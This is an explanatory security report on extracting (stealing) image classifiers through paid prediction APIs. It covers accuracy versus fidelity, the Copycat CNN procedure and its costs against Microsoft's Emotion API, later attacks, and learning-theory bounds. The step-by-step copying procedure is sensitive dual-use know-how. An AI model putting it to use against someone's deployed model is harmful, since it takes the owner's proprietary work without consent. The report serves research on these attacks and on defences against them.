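# Copying a classifier with in-distribution data, and defending it by perturbing its outputs or labels

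## What is model extraction, and what does the attacker start with?

Model extraction is building a working copy of a machine-learning model from its answers to queries. The attacker never sees inside the model, but sends inputs through whatever interface the owner provides and trains a second model on those inputs and the answers. Many papers call this model stealing, and *I Know What You Trained Last Summer* (Oliynyk, Mayer and Rauber, 2023), a survey of the field, lists seven other names. This report covers classifiers, which assign each input to one of a fixed set of classes. The model under attack is the target classifier (or the oracle, when it matters only as a source of labels), and the attacker's model is the copy.

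Model extraction predates the large trade in access to models. Lowd and Meek (2005), in *Adversarial Learning*, showed how a spammer could infer the weights of a simple spam filter by querying it, though the spammer wanted to get a message through with little effort, not to copy the filter exactly. Tramèr, Zhang and colleagues (2016), in *Stealing Machine Learning Models via Prediction APIs*, trained models in their own accounts on two commercial prediction services, Amazon and BigML, and then rebuilt them by querying them, in one case with 650 queries. The copies agreed with the originals on every input tested. Those models were small, and later attacks such as Copycat CNN (2018) targeted deep image classifiers.

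### A classifier for sale

Suppose a company sells access to a classifier that sorts photographs into ten classes: airplane, automobile, bird, cat, deer, dog, frog, horse, ship and truck. These are the classes of CIFAR-10, a public set of 60,000 small pictures on which researchers often test copying attacks. A customer uploads a photograph, pays a small fee and receives an answer.

The answer may be a full set of confidence scores, one probability per class: dog 0.90, cat 0.07, horse 0.02, and 0.01 spread over the rest. Or it may be only the top label, "dog", in which case the interface is hard-label. Jagielski, Carlini and colleagues (2019), in *High Accuracy and High Fidelity Extraction of Neural Networks*, list steps in between, such as the scores of the few likeliest classes. Scores are common in practice. AWS's *Rekognition / Client / detect_labels*, the manual page for a commercial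 image-labelling service, gives a sample answer of "lighthouse" at 98.46, "rock" at 79.21 and "sea" at 75.06. (Those figures add up to more than 100 because that service can attach several labels to one picture. The ten-class example allows only one.)

The company keeps the model's weights, architecture and training data secret. The weights are the numbers that determine what the network computes; ResNet-34, a common image network, has about 21 million of them. The architecture is the number and arrangement of the network's layers. *A Systematic Survey of Model Extraction Attacks and Defenses* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2025) describes this secrecy as usual for machine learning sold as a service, where customers typically pay per query and see only inputs and outputs.

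### Training, fine-tuning and distillation

For an input $x$, a neural-network classifier computes one raw number $z_k$ for each class $k$. A function called the softmax turns these numbers, the logits, into probabilities that sum to one:

$$p_k = \frac{e^{z_k}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}$$

Training adjusts the weights until the probabilities fit a set of labelled examples. The usual measure of misfit is the cross-entropy,

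$$H(y,p) = -\sum_k y_k \log p_k,$$

where $y_k$ is 1 for the true class and 0 for the others. For a photograph of a dog this is just minus the logarithm of the probability assigned to "dog": about 0.11 if that probability is 0.9, and 2.3 if it is 0.1. The training procedure takes a small batch of examples, works out which way to nudge each weight to lower the loss, nudges, and repeats many thousands of times.

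Few people now train an image classifier from random weights. Most start with a network that someone has already trained, often on ImageNet (over a million photographs in 1,000 classes), and continue training it on their own smaller dataset. This is called fine-tuning, and it needs less data because the network can already detect edges, textures and shapes. *Attackers Can Do Better* (Oliynyk, Mayer and Rauber, 2025) reports an attack on CIFAR-10 classifiers in which the attacker had only 1,000 pictures labelled by the target classifier. A small network trained from scratch on them reached about 50% accuracy, and a fine-tuned ResNet-18 reached about 82%. The two networks also differ in design, so fine-tuning may not explain the whole gap. Pre-trained networks are public, so the attacker and defender can start from the same one.

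A network can also learn from another network's outputs instead of human labels, so its training inputs don't need true labels. Hinton, Vinyals and Dean (2015), in *Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network*, called this distillation and used it to compress large models into small ones. They ran inputs through the large model and trained the small one to reproduce its probabilities. The probabilities of the wrong classes give the small model information that a label doesn't, such as that a picture of a BMW is more likely to be mistaken for a garbage truck than for a carrot, though both chances are small. On handwritten digits, a small network made 146 test errors after ordinary training and 74 when it was also trained to match a larger network, which made 67.

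Model extraction by training is the same procedure without the owner's consent. If $f$ is the target classifier and $g$ the copy, the attacker queries $f$ on unlabelled inputs $x_1,\dots,x_n$ and adjusts the weights of $g$ to reduce

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} H\big(f(x_i),\,g(x_i)\big).$$

Here $f(x_i)$ is the vector of returned scores or, at a hard-label interface, a vector with 1 for the returned label and 0 elsewhere. Hinton and his co-authors also softened the large model's probabilities by dividing its logits by a "temperature" $T$ before the softmax. An attacker doesn't have access to the target's logits, but can get the same result by raising each returned score to the power $1/T$ and rescaling the results to sum to one. Jagielski and colleagues trained copies this way with $T = 1.5$.

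### What counts as a copy

For most modern networks, an attacker cannot determine the secret weights from any number of queries because, as Jagielski and colleagues explain, different weights can produce the same outputs. Many networks use ReLU units, which pass positive numbers through and turn negative ones into zero. In such a network, multiplying a neuron's incoming weights and bias by a positive number $c$ and dividing its outgoing weights by $c$ leaves the outputs unchanged, as does reordering the neurons within a layer. The most an attacker can recover from queries is a functionally equivalent network, one with $g(x)=f(x)$ for every possible input.

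Some attacks try to recover the network itself. *Cryptanalytic Extraction of Neural Network Models* (2020) uses ideas from the analysis of ciphers to recover a network layer by layer, from pairs of inputs that differ in a few entries. According to the survey by Oliynyk and colleagues, such attacks need around 312 queries per parameter for a network with 210 parameters, and 12 per parameter for networks with tens of thousands. If the rate of 12 held for ResNet-34, the attack would need about 250 million queries.

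Copying function is a more modest goal, and it is the one that matters here. The copy may have a different architecture and entirely different weights, provided it gives suitable answers on the inputs its owner cares about. Two measures say how well it does. Take test inputs $x_1,\dots,x_n$ with true labels $y_1,\dots,y_n$, and let $f(x)$ and $g(x)$ now stand for top labels only:

$$\text{accuracy}(g) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \mathbb{1}[g(x_i)=y_i] \qquad\quad \text{fidelity}(g) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \mathbb{1}[g(x_i)=f(x_i)]$$

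The symbol $\mathbb{1}[\cdot]$ is 1 when the statement in brackets is true and 0 otherwise. Accuracy is the share of inputs the copy gets right. Fidelity is the share on which it agrees with the target classifier, right or wrong. Ten photographs are enough to separate the two:

| Photograph | True class | Target classifier | Copy A | Copy B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 7 | various | all correct | all correct | all correct |
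| 8 | ship | ship | ship | truck |
| 9 | cat | dog | dog | cat |
| 10 | deer | horse | horse | deer |
| **Accuracy** | | 8/10 | 8/10 | 9/10 |
| **Fidelity** | | | 10/10 | 7/10 |

Copy A reproduces the target's mistakes. Copy B is the better classifier and the worse likeness.

The same thing happens in real attacks. Oliynyk and colleagues trained a CIFAR-10 target from scratch to 93.61% accuracy, then copied it by fine-tuning a pre-trained network on 45,000 stolen labels. The copy was more accurate than the target, at 96.67%, and its fidelity, the share of pictures on which it agreed with the target, was 93.50%. It agreed on 98.44% of the pictures the target had labelled correctly, but on only 21.13% of those the target had mislabelled.

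The accuracies of the target and the copy limit how high or low fidelity can be. If the target has accuracy $a$ and the copy has accuracy $b$, both are right on at least a share $a+b-1$ of the inputs, and they disagree on at least a share $|a-b|$. Fidelity therefore lies between $a+b-1$ and $1-|a-b|$, which for this pair means between 90.28% and 96.94%. The models can disagree only on inputs that at least one of them gets wrong.

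### Who the attacker is, and what data they hold

Jagielski and colleagues divide attackers by motive. Some copy a model for reconnaissance, so they can study it and then fool the original, and they care most about fidelity. Others steal a model to use or sell it without paying for each query, and they care mainly about accuracy. This report is mainly concerned with theft. The thief has an ordinary customer's account, a public pre-trained network, enough computing power to fine-tune it, and a query budget, which is the number of inputs they can afford to have labelled. They know the task and can guess at a suitable architecture, but they don't know the original model's weights or training set.

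The attacker also has pictures. Jagielski and colleagues point out that this is natural to assume, since an attacker wants the classifier in order to label data. Attackers differ in how closely their pictures resemble the ones the company trained on. For the ten-class example, the possibilities are roughly as follows.

| Attacker's data | Example |
|---|---|
| Original training set | the CIFAR-10 photographs on which the company trained |
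| Other in-distribution data | CIFAR-10 photographs that the company left out of training |
| Problem-domain data | CINIC-10, a different and more varied set showing the same ten classes |
| Out-of-distribution data | ImageNet photographs of a thousand kinds of thing or, much further off, retina scans |
| Generated data | pictures of the ten classes from an image generator such as Stable Diffusion |

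In-distribution data are inputs drawn from the same distribution as the target's training data. Papers differ on how to classify inputs from a similar distribution. *Beyond Labeling Oracles* (Shafran, Shumailov and colleagues, 2023) counts all data from a different distribution as out-of-distribution, which would include CINIC-10. The 2023 survey has a separate category, problem-domain data, for data from a distribution that closely resembles the original. This distinction is worth keeping because problem-domain data is what a real attacker could most easily collect.

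Oliynyk and colleagues compared three of the five kinds of data under equal conditions. The target was a fine-tuned ResNet-34 with 97.14% accuracy that returned only its top label, and each copy was a ResNet-18 trained on 45,000 of those labels. Fidelity on CIFAR-10 test pictures was 95.44% with original data, 91.76% with CINIC-10 and 74.00% with generated pictures. The attacker could not easily have told that the CINIC-10 copy was better than the one trained on generated pictures, because fidelity on the attacker's own held-out pictures was 83.48% for the CINIC-10 copy and 97.50% for the other.

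The evidence for out-of-distribution data comes from a different set-up. In *Extraction of Complex DNN Models*, Atli, Szyller and colleagues (2019) sent 100,000 ImageNet photographs to a CIFAR-10 classifier with 94.6% accuracy, received full confidence scores, and obtained a copy with 88.2% accuracy. However, ImageNet contains many animals and vehicles, which are also what CIFAR-10 classifiers are trained to recognize. When the researchers sent retina scans to classifiers of everyday objects, birds, traffic signs and other subjects, the copies' accuracy was between 3.9% and 41.9%.

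Attacks that start with no pictures and generate their own queries have usually been the most expensive, often needing millions of queries. Shafran and colleagues compared the cost of attacks with the cost of having all 60,000 CIFAR-10 pictures labelled commercially, which they put at about $2,400. An attack with 20 million synthetic queries is cheaper than that only if each query costs less than $0.00012, while an attacker with 3,000 in-distribution pictures breaks even at 80 cents a label. Tramèr and colleagues reported in 2016 that Google charged at least 50 cents per thousand queries to other users' models, or $0.0005 each. At that rate, the first attack would have cost $10,000 and the second $1.50. The gap has since narrowed. *DiMEx* (2026) makes its queries with a pre-trained image generator and works with budgets typically below 100,000 queries. Even so, Shafran and colleagues found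 that access to in-distribution data mattered more to an attack's success than how the attacker chose the queries.

### The defender's bind

Honest customers of the ten-class service pay for correct labels on their photographs of animals and vehicles. A thief with in-distribution data sends the same sort of photographs. Atli and colleagues built a filter that was good at spotting queries unlike the training data, but they conceded that it would do no better than random guessing against this thief. They consider this weakness inherent to every detector that looks for unfamiliar inputs. They think rate limits and identity checks slow the thief down but also burden honest customers.

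Shafran and colleagues call an attacker who can sample purely from in-distribution data the strongest kind. They argue that no defence truly works against this attacker unless it corrupts the model's predictions on in-distribution inputs, which are the ones the model was built to handle. They don't prove this, and their argument leaves the defender some room. Customers may not need every confidence score to be exact, and some might accept an occasional wrong label if it harmed the attacker more than it harmed them.

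## How is a classifier copied by fine-tuning on problem-domain data?

Correia-Silva, Berriel and colleagues (2018) published an early extraction attack on deep image classifiers in *Copycat CNN*. (A CNN, or convolutional neural network, is a common type of image classifier.) They mainly wanted to show that an attacker could copy a classifier using unrelated pictures, but they also trained copies on problem-domain pictures, so their paper is the historical source for the attack described here.

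### The procedure

Against the ten-class photograph service, the attack would run like this:

1. Gather pictures of animals and vehicles, for instance by crawling the web.
2. Discard any labels that came with them.
3. Send each picture to the target classifier and store the answer as its stolen label. This is the only step with a fee per picture.
4. Take a public pre-trained network and replace its output layer. Correia-Silva and colleagues used VGG-16, whose last layer turns 4,096 numbers into one logit per class. For this service the attacker needs a new layer with ten outputs, which has 40,970 weights, all random at the start. The other layers keep the weights they already have.
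5. Fine-tune the network on the pictures and their stolen labels. Correia-Silva and colleagues found that five passes through the data were enough, and they did the work on a desktop computer with one consumer graphics card.
6. Test the copy on new pictures. Researchers have true labels for this. A thief may have to label some pictures by hand, or hold back some stolen labels and see how often the copy agrees with them.

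If several pre-trained networks are available, Correia-Silva and colleagues advise starting with the one whose task is closest to the target's. For example, to copy a facial expression classifier, they started from a network trained to recognize faces.

The loss in step 5 is the cross-entropy from the previous section, averaged over the attacker's pictures. For one picture, let $f_k$ be the target's score for class $k$ and $g_k$ the copy's. With top labels, only the term for the stolen label $\hat{y}$ is left:

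$$L_{\text{scores}} = -\sum_k f_k \log g_k \qquad\quad L_{\text{top}} = -\log g_{\hat{y}}$$

The two losses have slightly different gradients. For a single picture, the derivative of $L_{\text{scores}}$ with respect to the copy's logit for class $k$ is $g_k - f_k$. For $L_{\text{top}}$ it is $g_k - 1$ for the stolen label and $g_k$ for every other class. Suppose the target gives a photograph dog 0.90 and cat 0.07, and the half-trained copy gives it dog 0.60 and cat 0.30. Training on scores raises the dog logit in proportion to 0.30 and lowers the cat logit in proportion to 0.23. For training on the top label, the corresponding values are 0.40 and 0.30. Once the copy's scores match the target's, the gradient of $L_{\text{scores}}$ is zero, but training on the top label still raises the dog score towards 1. Correia-Silva and colleagues used top labels only.

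### Five networks

They tried the attack on three tasks: sorting faces into seven expressions, sorting CIFAR-10 pictures into nine classes (omitting frogs), and deciding whether a satellite picture shows a pedestrian crossing. For each task they trained five VGG-16 networks.

The target was trained on the original training set with true labels. The "true-label network" in the table below was trained on a smaller problem-domain set, also with true labels, and shows what someone could build without stealing labels. The problem-domain copy was trained on the same smaller set of pictures, but with stolen labels. The unrelated copy was trained with stolen labels on 3,420,662 pictures from ImageNet and Microsoft COCO, another public collection of everyday photographs. The combined copy is the unrelated copy after further fine-tuning on the problem-domain pictures and their stolen labels.

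The problem-domain pictures came from a different source than the target's training pictures. The attacker used a separate database of faces for expressions and STL-10, a dataset modelled on CIFAR-10, for objects. For crosswalks, the target was trained on pictures from Europe, and the attacker had pictures from America and Asia.

| Network | Expressions | Objects | Crosswalks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Target | 88.7% | 95.3% | 95.8% |
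| True-label network | 82.5% | 82.1% | 92.8% |
| Problem-domain copy | 83.4% | 90.0% | 94.9% |
| Unrelated copy | 83.0% | 94.0% | 95.0% |
| Combined copy | 87.4% | 94.0% | 95.1% |

These accuracies are averages over the classes, so a rare class counts as much as a common one. The problem-domain copy came within 5.3 points of the target on expressions and objects, and within 0.9 on crosswalks. It also beat the network trained on true labels every time, though whether labels taken from the target are better than purchased ones is a separate question.

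### Copying a commercial service

Correia-Silva and colleagues then attacked a real product, Microsoft Azure's Emotion API, which sorted faces by expression, using the same pictures as in the expressions task. In 2018 the service charged 10 cents per thousand pictures.

| | Problem-domain pictures | Unrelated pictures |
|---|---|---|
| Queries | 65,660 | 3,420,662 |
| Cost | $6.57 | $342.07 |
| Time to collect labels | 1 h 49 min | 3 days 23 h |
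| Accuracy of the copy | 35.4% | 34.1% |

The API itself scored 35.1% on their test pictures, and the combined copy scored 34.8%. Neither the API nor the copies did well, since random guessing among seven expressions would give about 14%. The researchers report that the copies reached 97.3% to 100.8% of the API's performance, but these percentages are ratios of accuracies, and two weak classifiers can have the same accuracy while making different mistakes. By the bounds given earlier, if the classes were equally common, accuracies of 35.1% and 35.4% would allow any fidelity from 0% to 99.7%. The same bounds are much tighter for the objects task, where the unrelated copy must have agreed with its target on 89.3% to 98.7% of test pictures.

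The experiment shows that an attacker with problem-domain pictures could collect enough of a commercial model's answers to match its accuracy, at least on this test, for less than $7 and in under two hours.

### Was the comparison fair?

The experiments compared small sets of problem-domain pictures with an enormous set of unrelated ones, which was 52 times as large in the Azure test. This difference in size may explain why the unrelated pictures did as well as the problem-domain ones, or better, in the table.

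The gap in variety was even wider. *Copycat CNN* (Correia da Silva, 2023), a doctoral thesis by the lead researcher, reports that 980 of the 65,660 problem-domain queries were original photographs. The rest were altered versions, made by cropping, rotating, blurring, changing the contrast and so on. Each photograph was altered in 22 ways, with three versions of each, which made 67 pictures including the original.

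This practice, called augmentation, is standard in training image classifiers, and the altered pictures normally inherit the original's label, as they did in the sets with true labels. In the stolen-label sets, the attacker sent each altered picture to the target as a separate query and received a new label, which could differ from the original's. The attacker therefore learned how the target responds to blurred and rotated faces, but paid for 67 answers per photograph. Stealing one label per photograph and reusing it for the altered versions would have cost about 10 cents in all. The researchers didn't test that cheaper method, so the experiment can't show how much the extra labels helped.

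Some of the supposedly unrelated pictures were related to the task, because ImageNet overlaps with the CIFAR-10 classes. The problem-domain set, STL-10, also overlaps with ImageNet, since all its pictures came from there, according to the dataset catalogue of the machine-learning library TensorFlow. The 94.0% for objects is therefore weak evidence that an attacker can do without relevant data. The expressions and crosswalk results are better evidence, since few ImageNet pictures resemble a cropped face or a street seen from above.

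Two further choices favoured the attacker in every task. The copies had the same architecture as the target, and both started from pre-trained networks.

### What the second round of fine-tuning added

When an attacker had already trained a copy on millions of other pictures, adding problem-domain pictures raised its accuracy on expressions by 4.4 points, from 83.0% to 87.4%. The gain was 0.1 points on crosswalks and 0.7 on the Azure test, and there was none on objects. On the Azure test, this combined copy was still less accurate than the one trained on problem-domain pictures alone.

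The crosswalk copy had little room to improve because it was already within 0.8 points of its target. The shared source of the two sets probably explains much of the result in the objects task. The Azure differences are too small to interpret. In a follow-up paper, the researchers report that the expressions test set had 1,236 pictures. At that size, an accuracy near 35% has a standard error of about 1.4 points from the choice of test pictures alone. The expressions gain is much larger than that, so it was the one clear benefit in 2018.

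It shrank in the follow-up. In *Copycat CNN*, published in the journal *Pattern Recognition*, Correia-Silva, Berriel and colleagues (2021) repeated the work with seven tasks, dropping crosswalks. They stopped subtracting the average of the target's training pictures from the copy's inputs, as they had done in 2018, although a real attacker wouldn't know that average. They also removed duplicates from the unrelated set, which left 3,088,392 pictures, and balanced the stolen labels by repeating pictures from rare classes and dropping some from common ones.

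The expressions target was as accurate as before, at 88.7%, but the unrelated copy now reached 98.1% of the target's accuracy, up from 93.7%. The second round of fine-tuning raised this to 99.4%, a gain of 1.3 points, compared with 4.9 points in 2018. An attacker who trained the unrelated copy better could therefore get most of the benefit seen in 2018 without any problem-domain pictures. The researchers didn't test the changes one at a time, so it isn't clear which of them mattered.

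The table gives each copy's accuracy as a percentage of its target's. The picture counts, before augmentation, are from Correia da Silva's thesis.

| Task | Classes | Problem-domain pictures | Problem-domain copy | Unrelated copy | Combined copy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human actions | 101 | 32,428 | 58.3% | 96.7% | 97.1% |
| Traffic signs | 30 | 2,074 | 84.2% | 100.0% | 98.9% |
| Handwritten digits | 10 | 55,000 | 94.5% | 99.6% | 99.7% |
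| House numbers | 10 | 26,032 | 98.7% | 99.0% | 99.1% |
| Objects | 9 | 11,700 | 94.4% | 98.4% | 98.7% |
| Expressions | 7 | 980 | 93.8% | 98.1% | 99.4% |
| Pedestrians | 2 | 19,600 | 98.6% | 99.7% | 99.8% |

The second round added less than 0.2 points on average across the seven tasks, and on traffic signs it lowered the result by 1.1 points. The attacker had only about 2,000 sign images, from a different collection than the target's, so the last stage of training may have fitted the copy to that collection and undone some of what it had already learned. Small differences in this table may also be due to chance. When the researchers trained the expressions target three times from different random starts and copied each one, the copies averaged 96.68% of their target's accuracy, with a standard deviation of 1.32 points.

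The problem-domain column is the most relevant to an attacker with good data, and its results vary widely. The result for human actions was the worst. The 32,428 pictures for that task are video frames, and frames from one video look much alike, so the attacker had far less variety than that many separate pictures would give. The two best results were for house numbers and pedestrians, where the attacker's pictures came from the same dataset as the target's training pictures. This report defines such pictures as in-distribution data, and about 20,000 to 26,000 of them did nearly as well as three million unrelated ones. The digits attacker had 55,000 pictures, but from a different collection of handwriting, and reached only 94.5%. The comparison is only suggestive because the tasks differ, but it fits the CIFAR-10 results in the previous section, where original data produced a closer copy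 than CINIC-10.

### How many queries, and at what price?

Most attacks in the 2021 experiments did not need all three million unrelated pictures. Accuracy levelled off at around 100,000 pictures on most tasks, and at about a million on the human-actions task, which has 101 classes. For some tasks, adding problem-domain pictures lowered this number further.

Copying the Azure service took more pictures. With a million unrelated pictures, the copy reached 90.3% of the API's performance, and with 1.5 million it reached 96.2%. Doubling that to three million added only 0.2 points. By then Microsoft had raised the price tenfold, to $1 per thousand queries, so a copy at the 90% level cost about $1,000. At that price, the 65,660 problem-domain queries from 2018 would have cost $65.66. The training procedures were not identical, but the difference in cost is large enough to make relevant pictures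 the obvious choice for anyone who can get them.

A company could try to deter copying by charging more per query. Correia-Silva and colleagues calculated the price at which querying the target would cost as much as having its training set labelled commercially. For objects, labelling 45,000 pictures would cost $1,575, and an attacker needed 100,000 queries with unrelated pictures to pass 90% of the target's accuracy, so the break-even price is $15.75 per thousand queries. For expressions it is $3.80. An attacker whose pictures are closer to the task needs fewer queries, so deterring them would take a higher price, which honest customers would also have to pay.

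In 2021 the researchers also used the unrelated pictures to copy their VGG-16 targets into AlexNet, an older and less capable architecture. These copies had between 78.0% and 99.2% of the target's accuracy. Much of the shortfall came from AlexNet itself, since the copies had between 92.9% and 107.6% of the accuracy of an AlexNet trained on the original data and true labels.

### What has superseded these results

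Later attacks improved on Copycat CNN, mostly for attackers without relevant data. *A framework for the extraction of Deep Neural Networks* (2019) lists Copycat CNN as unsuited to a limited query budget and presents its own method as suited to one. In *Knockoff Nets*, Orekondy, Schiele and Fritz (2019) made copies using random pictures, sometimes with a learning algorithm to choose which to send, and estimated that a reasonable copy of an image-analysis service could cost as little as $30. Correia da Silva's thesis describes another 2019 attack, on a CIFAR-10 classifier, in which the attacker blended pairs of ImageNet pictures before sending them. When the target returned only its top label, a copy trained on blended pictures reached 99% of the target's accuracy, compared with 96.7% for one trained on ordinary pictures.

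*Data-Free Model Extraction* (Truong, Maini and colleagues, 2021) uses no real pictures. It trains a generator to produce inputs on which the target and the copy disagree, then trains the copy on the target's answers to those inputs. *Assessing Risk of Stealing Proprietary Models for Medical Imaging Tasks* (2025) describes attacks on medical classifiers that use far fewer queries, only 5,000, and receive only the target's top label for each. The attacker first trains a model on the pictures the target has labelled, then also uses the remaining unlabelled pictures.

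Oliynyk, Mayer and colleagues (2025) reviewed 47 attacks on image classifiers in *I Stolenly Swear That I Am Up to (No) Good*. They found problem-domain data the least developed of the settings they distinguish by the attacker's data, though they think it may be the most practical. They also found that few of the attacks can be fairly compared, because researchers assume different things about what the attacker knows and often don't report whether the copy started from a pre-trained network. The controlled comparison in *Attackers Can Do Better* (2025) is now better evidence than either Copycat paper for how the attacker's data affects a copy.

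## Why should in-distribution data be enough to recover the classifier's behaviour?

A thief's copy has to agree with the target only on the inputs its users will send. For the ten-class service these are photographs of animals and vehicles, a tiny part of all possible arrangements of pixels. The argument that in-distribution data is enough for this has five premises:

1. The attacker's queries come from the distribution on which users will judge the copy.
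2. The answers carry information about how the target classifies those inputs.
3. Some setting of the copy's weights reproduces the target's answers on that distribution, or comes close.
4. Training finds a setting that fits the answers well.
5. The attacker has enough queries that a badly wrong copy is unlikely to fit them all by luck.

If all five hold, the copy should rarely disagree with the target on new inputs from that distribution, but it may behave quite differently on other inputs. Jagielski and colleagues prove that some small networks are very hard to copy on every input. For example, a two-layer network of width 12 can give a non-zero output for just one of the 4.3 billion combinations of four pixel values, and in the worst case an attacker has to try them all to find it. Missing that combination doesn't matter to an attacker whose users never send it.

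Karmakar and Basu (2023), in *Marich*, define a copy by comparing its answers with the target's over a chosen distribution of queries, so what counts as a copy depends on that distribution. The definition reduces to ordinary fidelity if the distribution is that of the target's own data, and to functional equivalence if it is uniform over all possible inputs.

### How many queries the theory asks for

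*Exploring Connections Between Active Learning and Model Extraction* (Chandrasekaran, Chaudhuri and colleagues, 2019) treats extraction as a problem in learning theory, with the target classifier as the oracle that supplies the labels. In the usual framework, "probably approximately correct" learning, a learner succeeds if, with probability at least $1-\delta$, the classifier it produces is wrong on at most a fraction $\varepsilon$ of new inputs.

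The simplest version assumes that the attacker picks the copy from a finite set $H$ of candidate classifiers, one of which gives the same answers as the target. Consider a bad candidate, meaning one that disagrees with the target on more than a share $\varepsilon$ of the distribution. The chance that it matches the target on one random query is below $1-\varepsilon$. The chance that it matches on $m$ independent queries is below $(1-\varepsilon)^m$, which is at most $e^{-\varepsilon m}$. There are at most $|H|$ bad candidates, so the chance that any of them matches every answer is at most $|H|e^{-\varepsilon m}$. This is no more than $\delta$ if

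$$m \ge \frac{1}{\varepsilon}\left(\ln|H| + \ln\frac{1}{\delta}\right).$$

Suppose there are $2^{100}$ candidates, and the attacker wants at most 5% disagreement with 99% confidence. Then $\ln|H|$ is about 69.3, $\ln(1/\delta)$ is about 4.6, and the attacker needs 1,479 queries. Doubling the number of candidates adds only about 14 queries, but halving the allowed disagreement doubles the total.

Here $\varepsilon$ measures how often the copy disagrees with the oracle, whether or not the oracle is right. If the oracle labels every deer a horse, a perfect copy does too, and its $\varepsilon$ is zero. An attacker who cares about true labels can bound the copy's error rate by adding $\varepsilon$ to the oracle's error rate. If the oracle is wrong on 3% of inputs and the copy disagrees with it on 5%, the copy is wrong on at most 8%.

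Extraction is easier than ordinary learning in one respect. The target's labels come from a fixed function that another network of the same design could reproduce exactly, which Chandrasekaran and colleagues call the realizable case. Human labels may be inconsistent, and perhaps no candidate model fits them all. The realizable case no longer applies if the defender deliberately returns wrong labels.

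### Why the bound says little about large networks

ResNet-18, a common choice for the copy, has about 11 million weights. If each is a 32-bit number, there are $2^{352{,}000{,}000}$ possible settings, and the formula requires nearly 5 billion queries to guarantee at most 5% disagreement. Yet in the CIFAR-10 experiments described below, a ResNet-18 copy reached less than 5% disagreement with 45,000 queries. With that many queries, the formula gives the same guarantee only for a set of about $2^{3{,}239}$ candidates, any of which could be identified with about 400 bytes.

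The formula is correct, but it allows for the worst candidate that fits the answers, and training doesn't pick the worst. Bad candidates surely exist, because a large network can fit even randomly assigned labels. Training avoids them because pre-training gives the copy a good starting point and gradient descent tends to settle on solutions that also work for similar pictures, though these effects are harder to put into a formula.

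A label from ten classes carries at most 3.3 bits, so 45,000 labels carry at most about 19 kilobytes, while the weights of ResNet-18 take up about 45 megabytes. This again implies that most of the information in the copy comes from its pre-training, its architecture and the pictures.

Jagielski and colleagues cite a discouraging proof that, for deep networks with random weights, a broad family of learning methods, including gradient descent, needs exponentially more samples as depth increases. But the weights of a trained image classifier are far from random. Neither the bound nor this proof predicts how well an attack on a real classifier will work, so the premises have to be tested by experiment.

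### When the pictures come from a nearby distribution

An attacker with problem-domain data violates the first premise. Let $P$ be the distribution of the attacker's pictures and $Q$ the distribution on which users will judge the copy. The usual measure of how far apart they are is the total variation distance, which *A survey on domain adaptation theory* (2020) describes informally as the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions can assign to the same event:

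$$d_{TV}(P,Q) = \sup_A |P(A) - Q(A)|$$

"The copy and the target disagree" is one such event. Its probability under $Q$ can therefore exceed its probability under $P$ by at most the distance:

$$\Pr_{x\sim Q}[g(x)\ne f(x)] \;\le\; \Pr_{x\sim P}[g(x)\ne f(x)] + d_{TV}(P,Q)$$

*On the Theoretical Equivalence of Several Trade-Off Curves Assessing Statistical Proximity* (2020) gives this bound for ordinary classification and credits it to Ben-David and colleagues (2010). The bound may need an extra term in that setting because two datasets can follow different labelling rules. For instance, only one may count a cow as a deer. Here the same target labels both datasets, so the attacker's bound doesn't need that term.

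The bound has little practical use as a guarantee. *Generalizing to Unseen Domains* (2021) points out that total variation tends to be very large and is hard to estimate from samples. It measures the largest difference between the probabilities that the two distributions assign to any event, including events unrelated to where the two models disagree. If a trivial difference, such as sharpness, always distinguished the two kinds of picture, the distance would be 1 and the bound would allow any amount of disagreement.

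The same reasoning in reverse can show that two distributions are far apart. The CIFAR-10 copy trained on generated pictures, described in the first section, disagreed with its target on 2.5% of held-out generated pictures and 26% of real ones. Unless chance explains much of the gap between these rates, the total variation distance between generated and real pictures must be at least about 0.23.

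### What happened on CIFAR-10

Oliynyk and colleagues test the premises most thoroughly in *Attackers Can Do Better*. They trained three CIFAR-10 targets: a SimpleNet with about 5 million weights (91.76% accuracy), a ResNet-34 trained from scratch (93.61%) and a ResNet-34 fine-tuned from ImageNet weights (97.14%). They made 180 copies of each, varying the copy's architecture, the pictures, the number of queries and how the queries were chosen. The targets returned only top labels.

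These are the accuracies of ResNet-18 copies of the 97.14% target on the CIFAR-10 test set:

| Pictures labelled | Original (CIFAR-10) | CINIC-10 | Generated |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 82.56% | 73.20% | 66.83% |
| 5,000 | 88.73% | 83.81% | 71.97% |
| 10,000 | 92.07% | 86.13% | 70.46% |
| 20,000 | 93.87% | 89.01% | 69.01% |
| 45,000 | 95.39% | 91.44% | 73.81% |

A thousand original pictures helped the attacker more than 45,000 generated ones. The copy trained on generated pictures did well on held-out generated pictures, so the generated training data probably helped less because it was unlike the test pictures, as we would expect from the first premise.

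With original pictures, more queries always reduced disagreement, but by much less than the formula for a finite class would suggest. In the formula, disagreement is inversely proportional to the number of queries. Here, 45 times as many queries reduced it from 17.3% to 4.6%, a factor of 3.8. If that trend continued, halving the disagreement again would take roughly seven times as many pictures, which is more than CIFAR-10 contains.

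When SimpleNet copied SimpleNet, a perfect copy was possible, because the target's own weights would have been one. With 45,000 original pictures, the copy still disagreed with the target on 9.4% of test pictures. A pre-trained ResNet-34 did slightly better against the same target, at 8.1%. The shortfall must have come mainly from the training or the limited set of answers, not from a lack of capacity. With only 1,000 pictures, ResNet-18 made closer copies of all three targets than the larger ResNet-34 did, and ResNet-34 was best only when it had more pictures. Oliynyk and colleagues conclude that attackers should choose an architecture that suits their own data, and that it needn't match the target's.

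Choosing queries carefully could in theory greatly reduce the number needed. Chandrasekaran and colleagues give the example of finding the point on a line where labels switch from −1 to +1. Locating it to within a fraction $\varepsilon$ of the data takes roughly $1/\varepsilon$ random queries, but only about $\log_2(1/\varepsilon)$ with binary search. For 1%, that is about 100 queries compared with 7. Photographs have no such simple ordering. With original pictures and budgets of 1,000 to 20,000 queries, Oliynyk and colleagues' best selection methods raised the fidelity of ResNet-18 copies of the 93.61% target by only 0.5 to 1.7 points.

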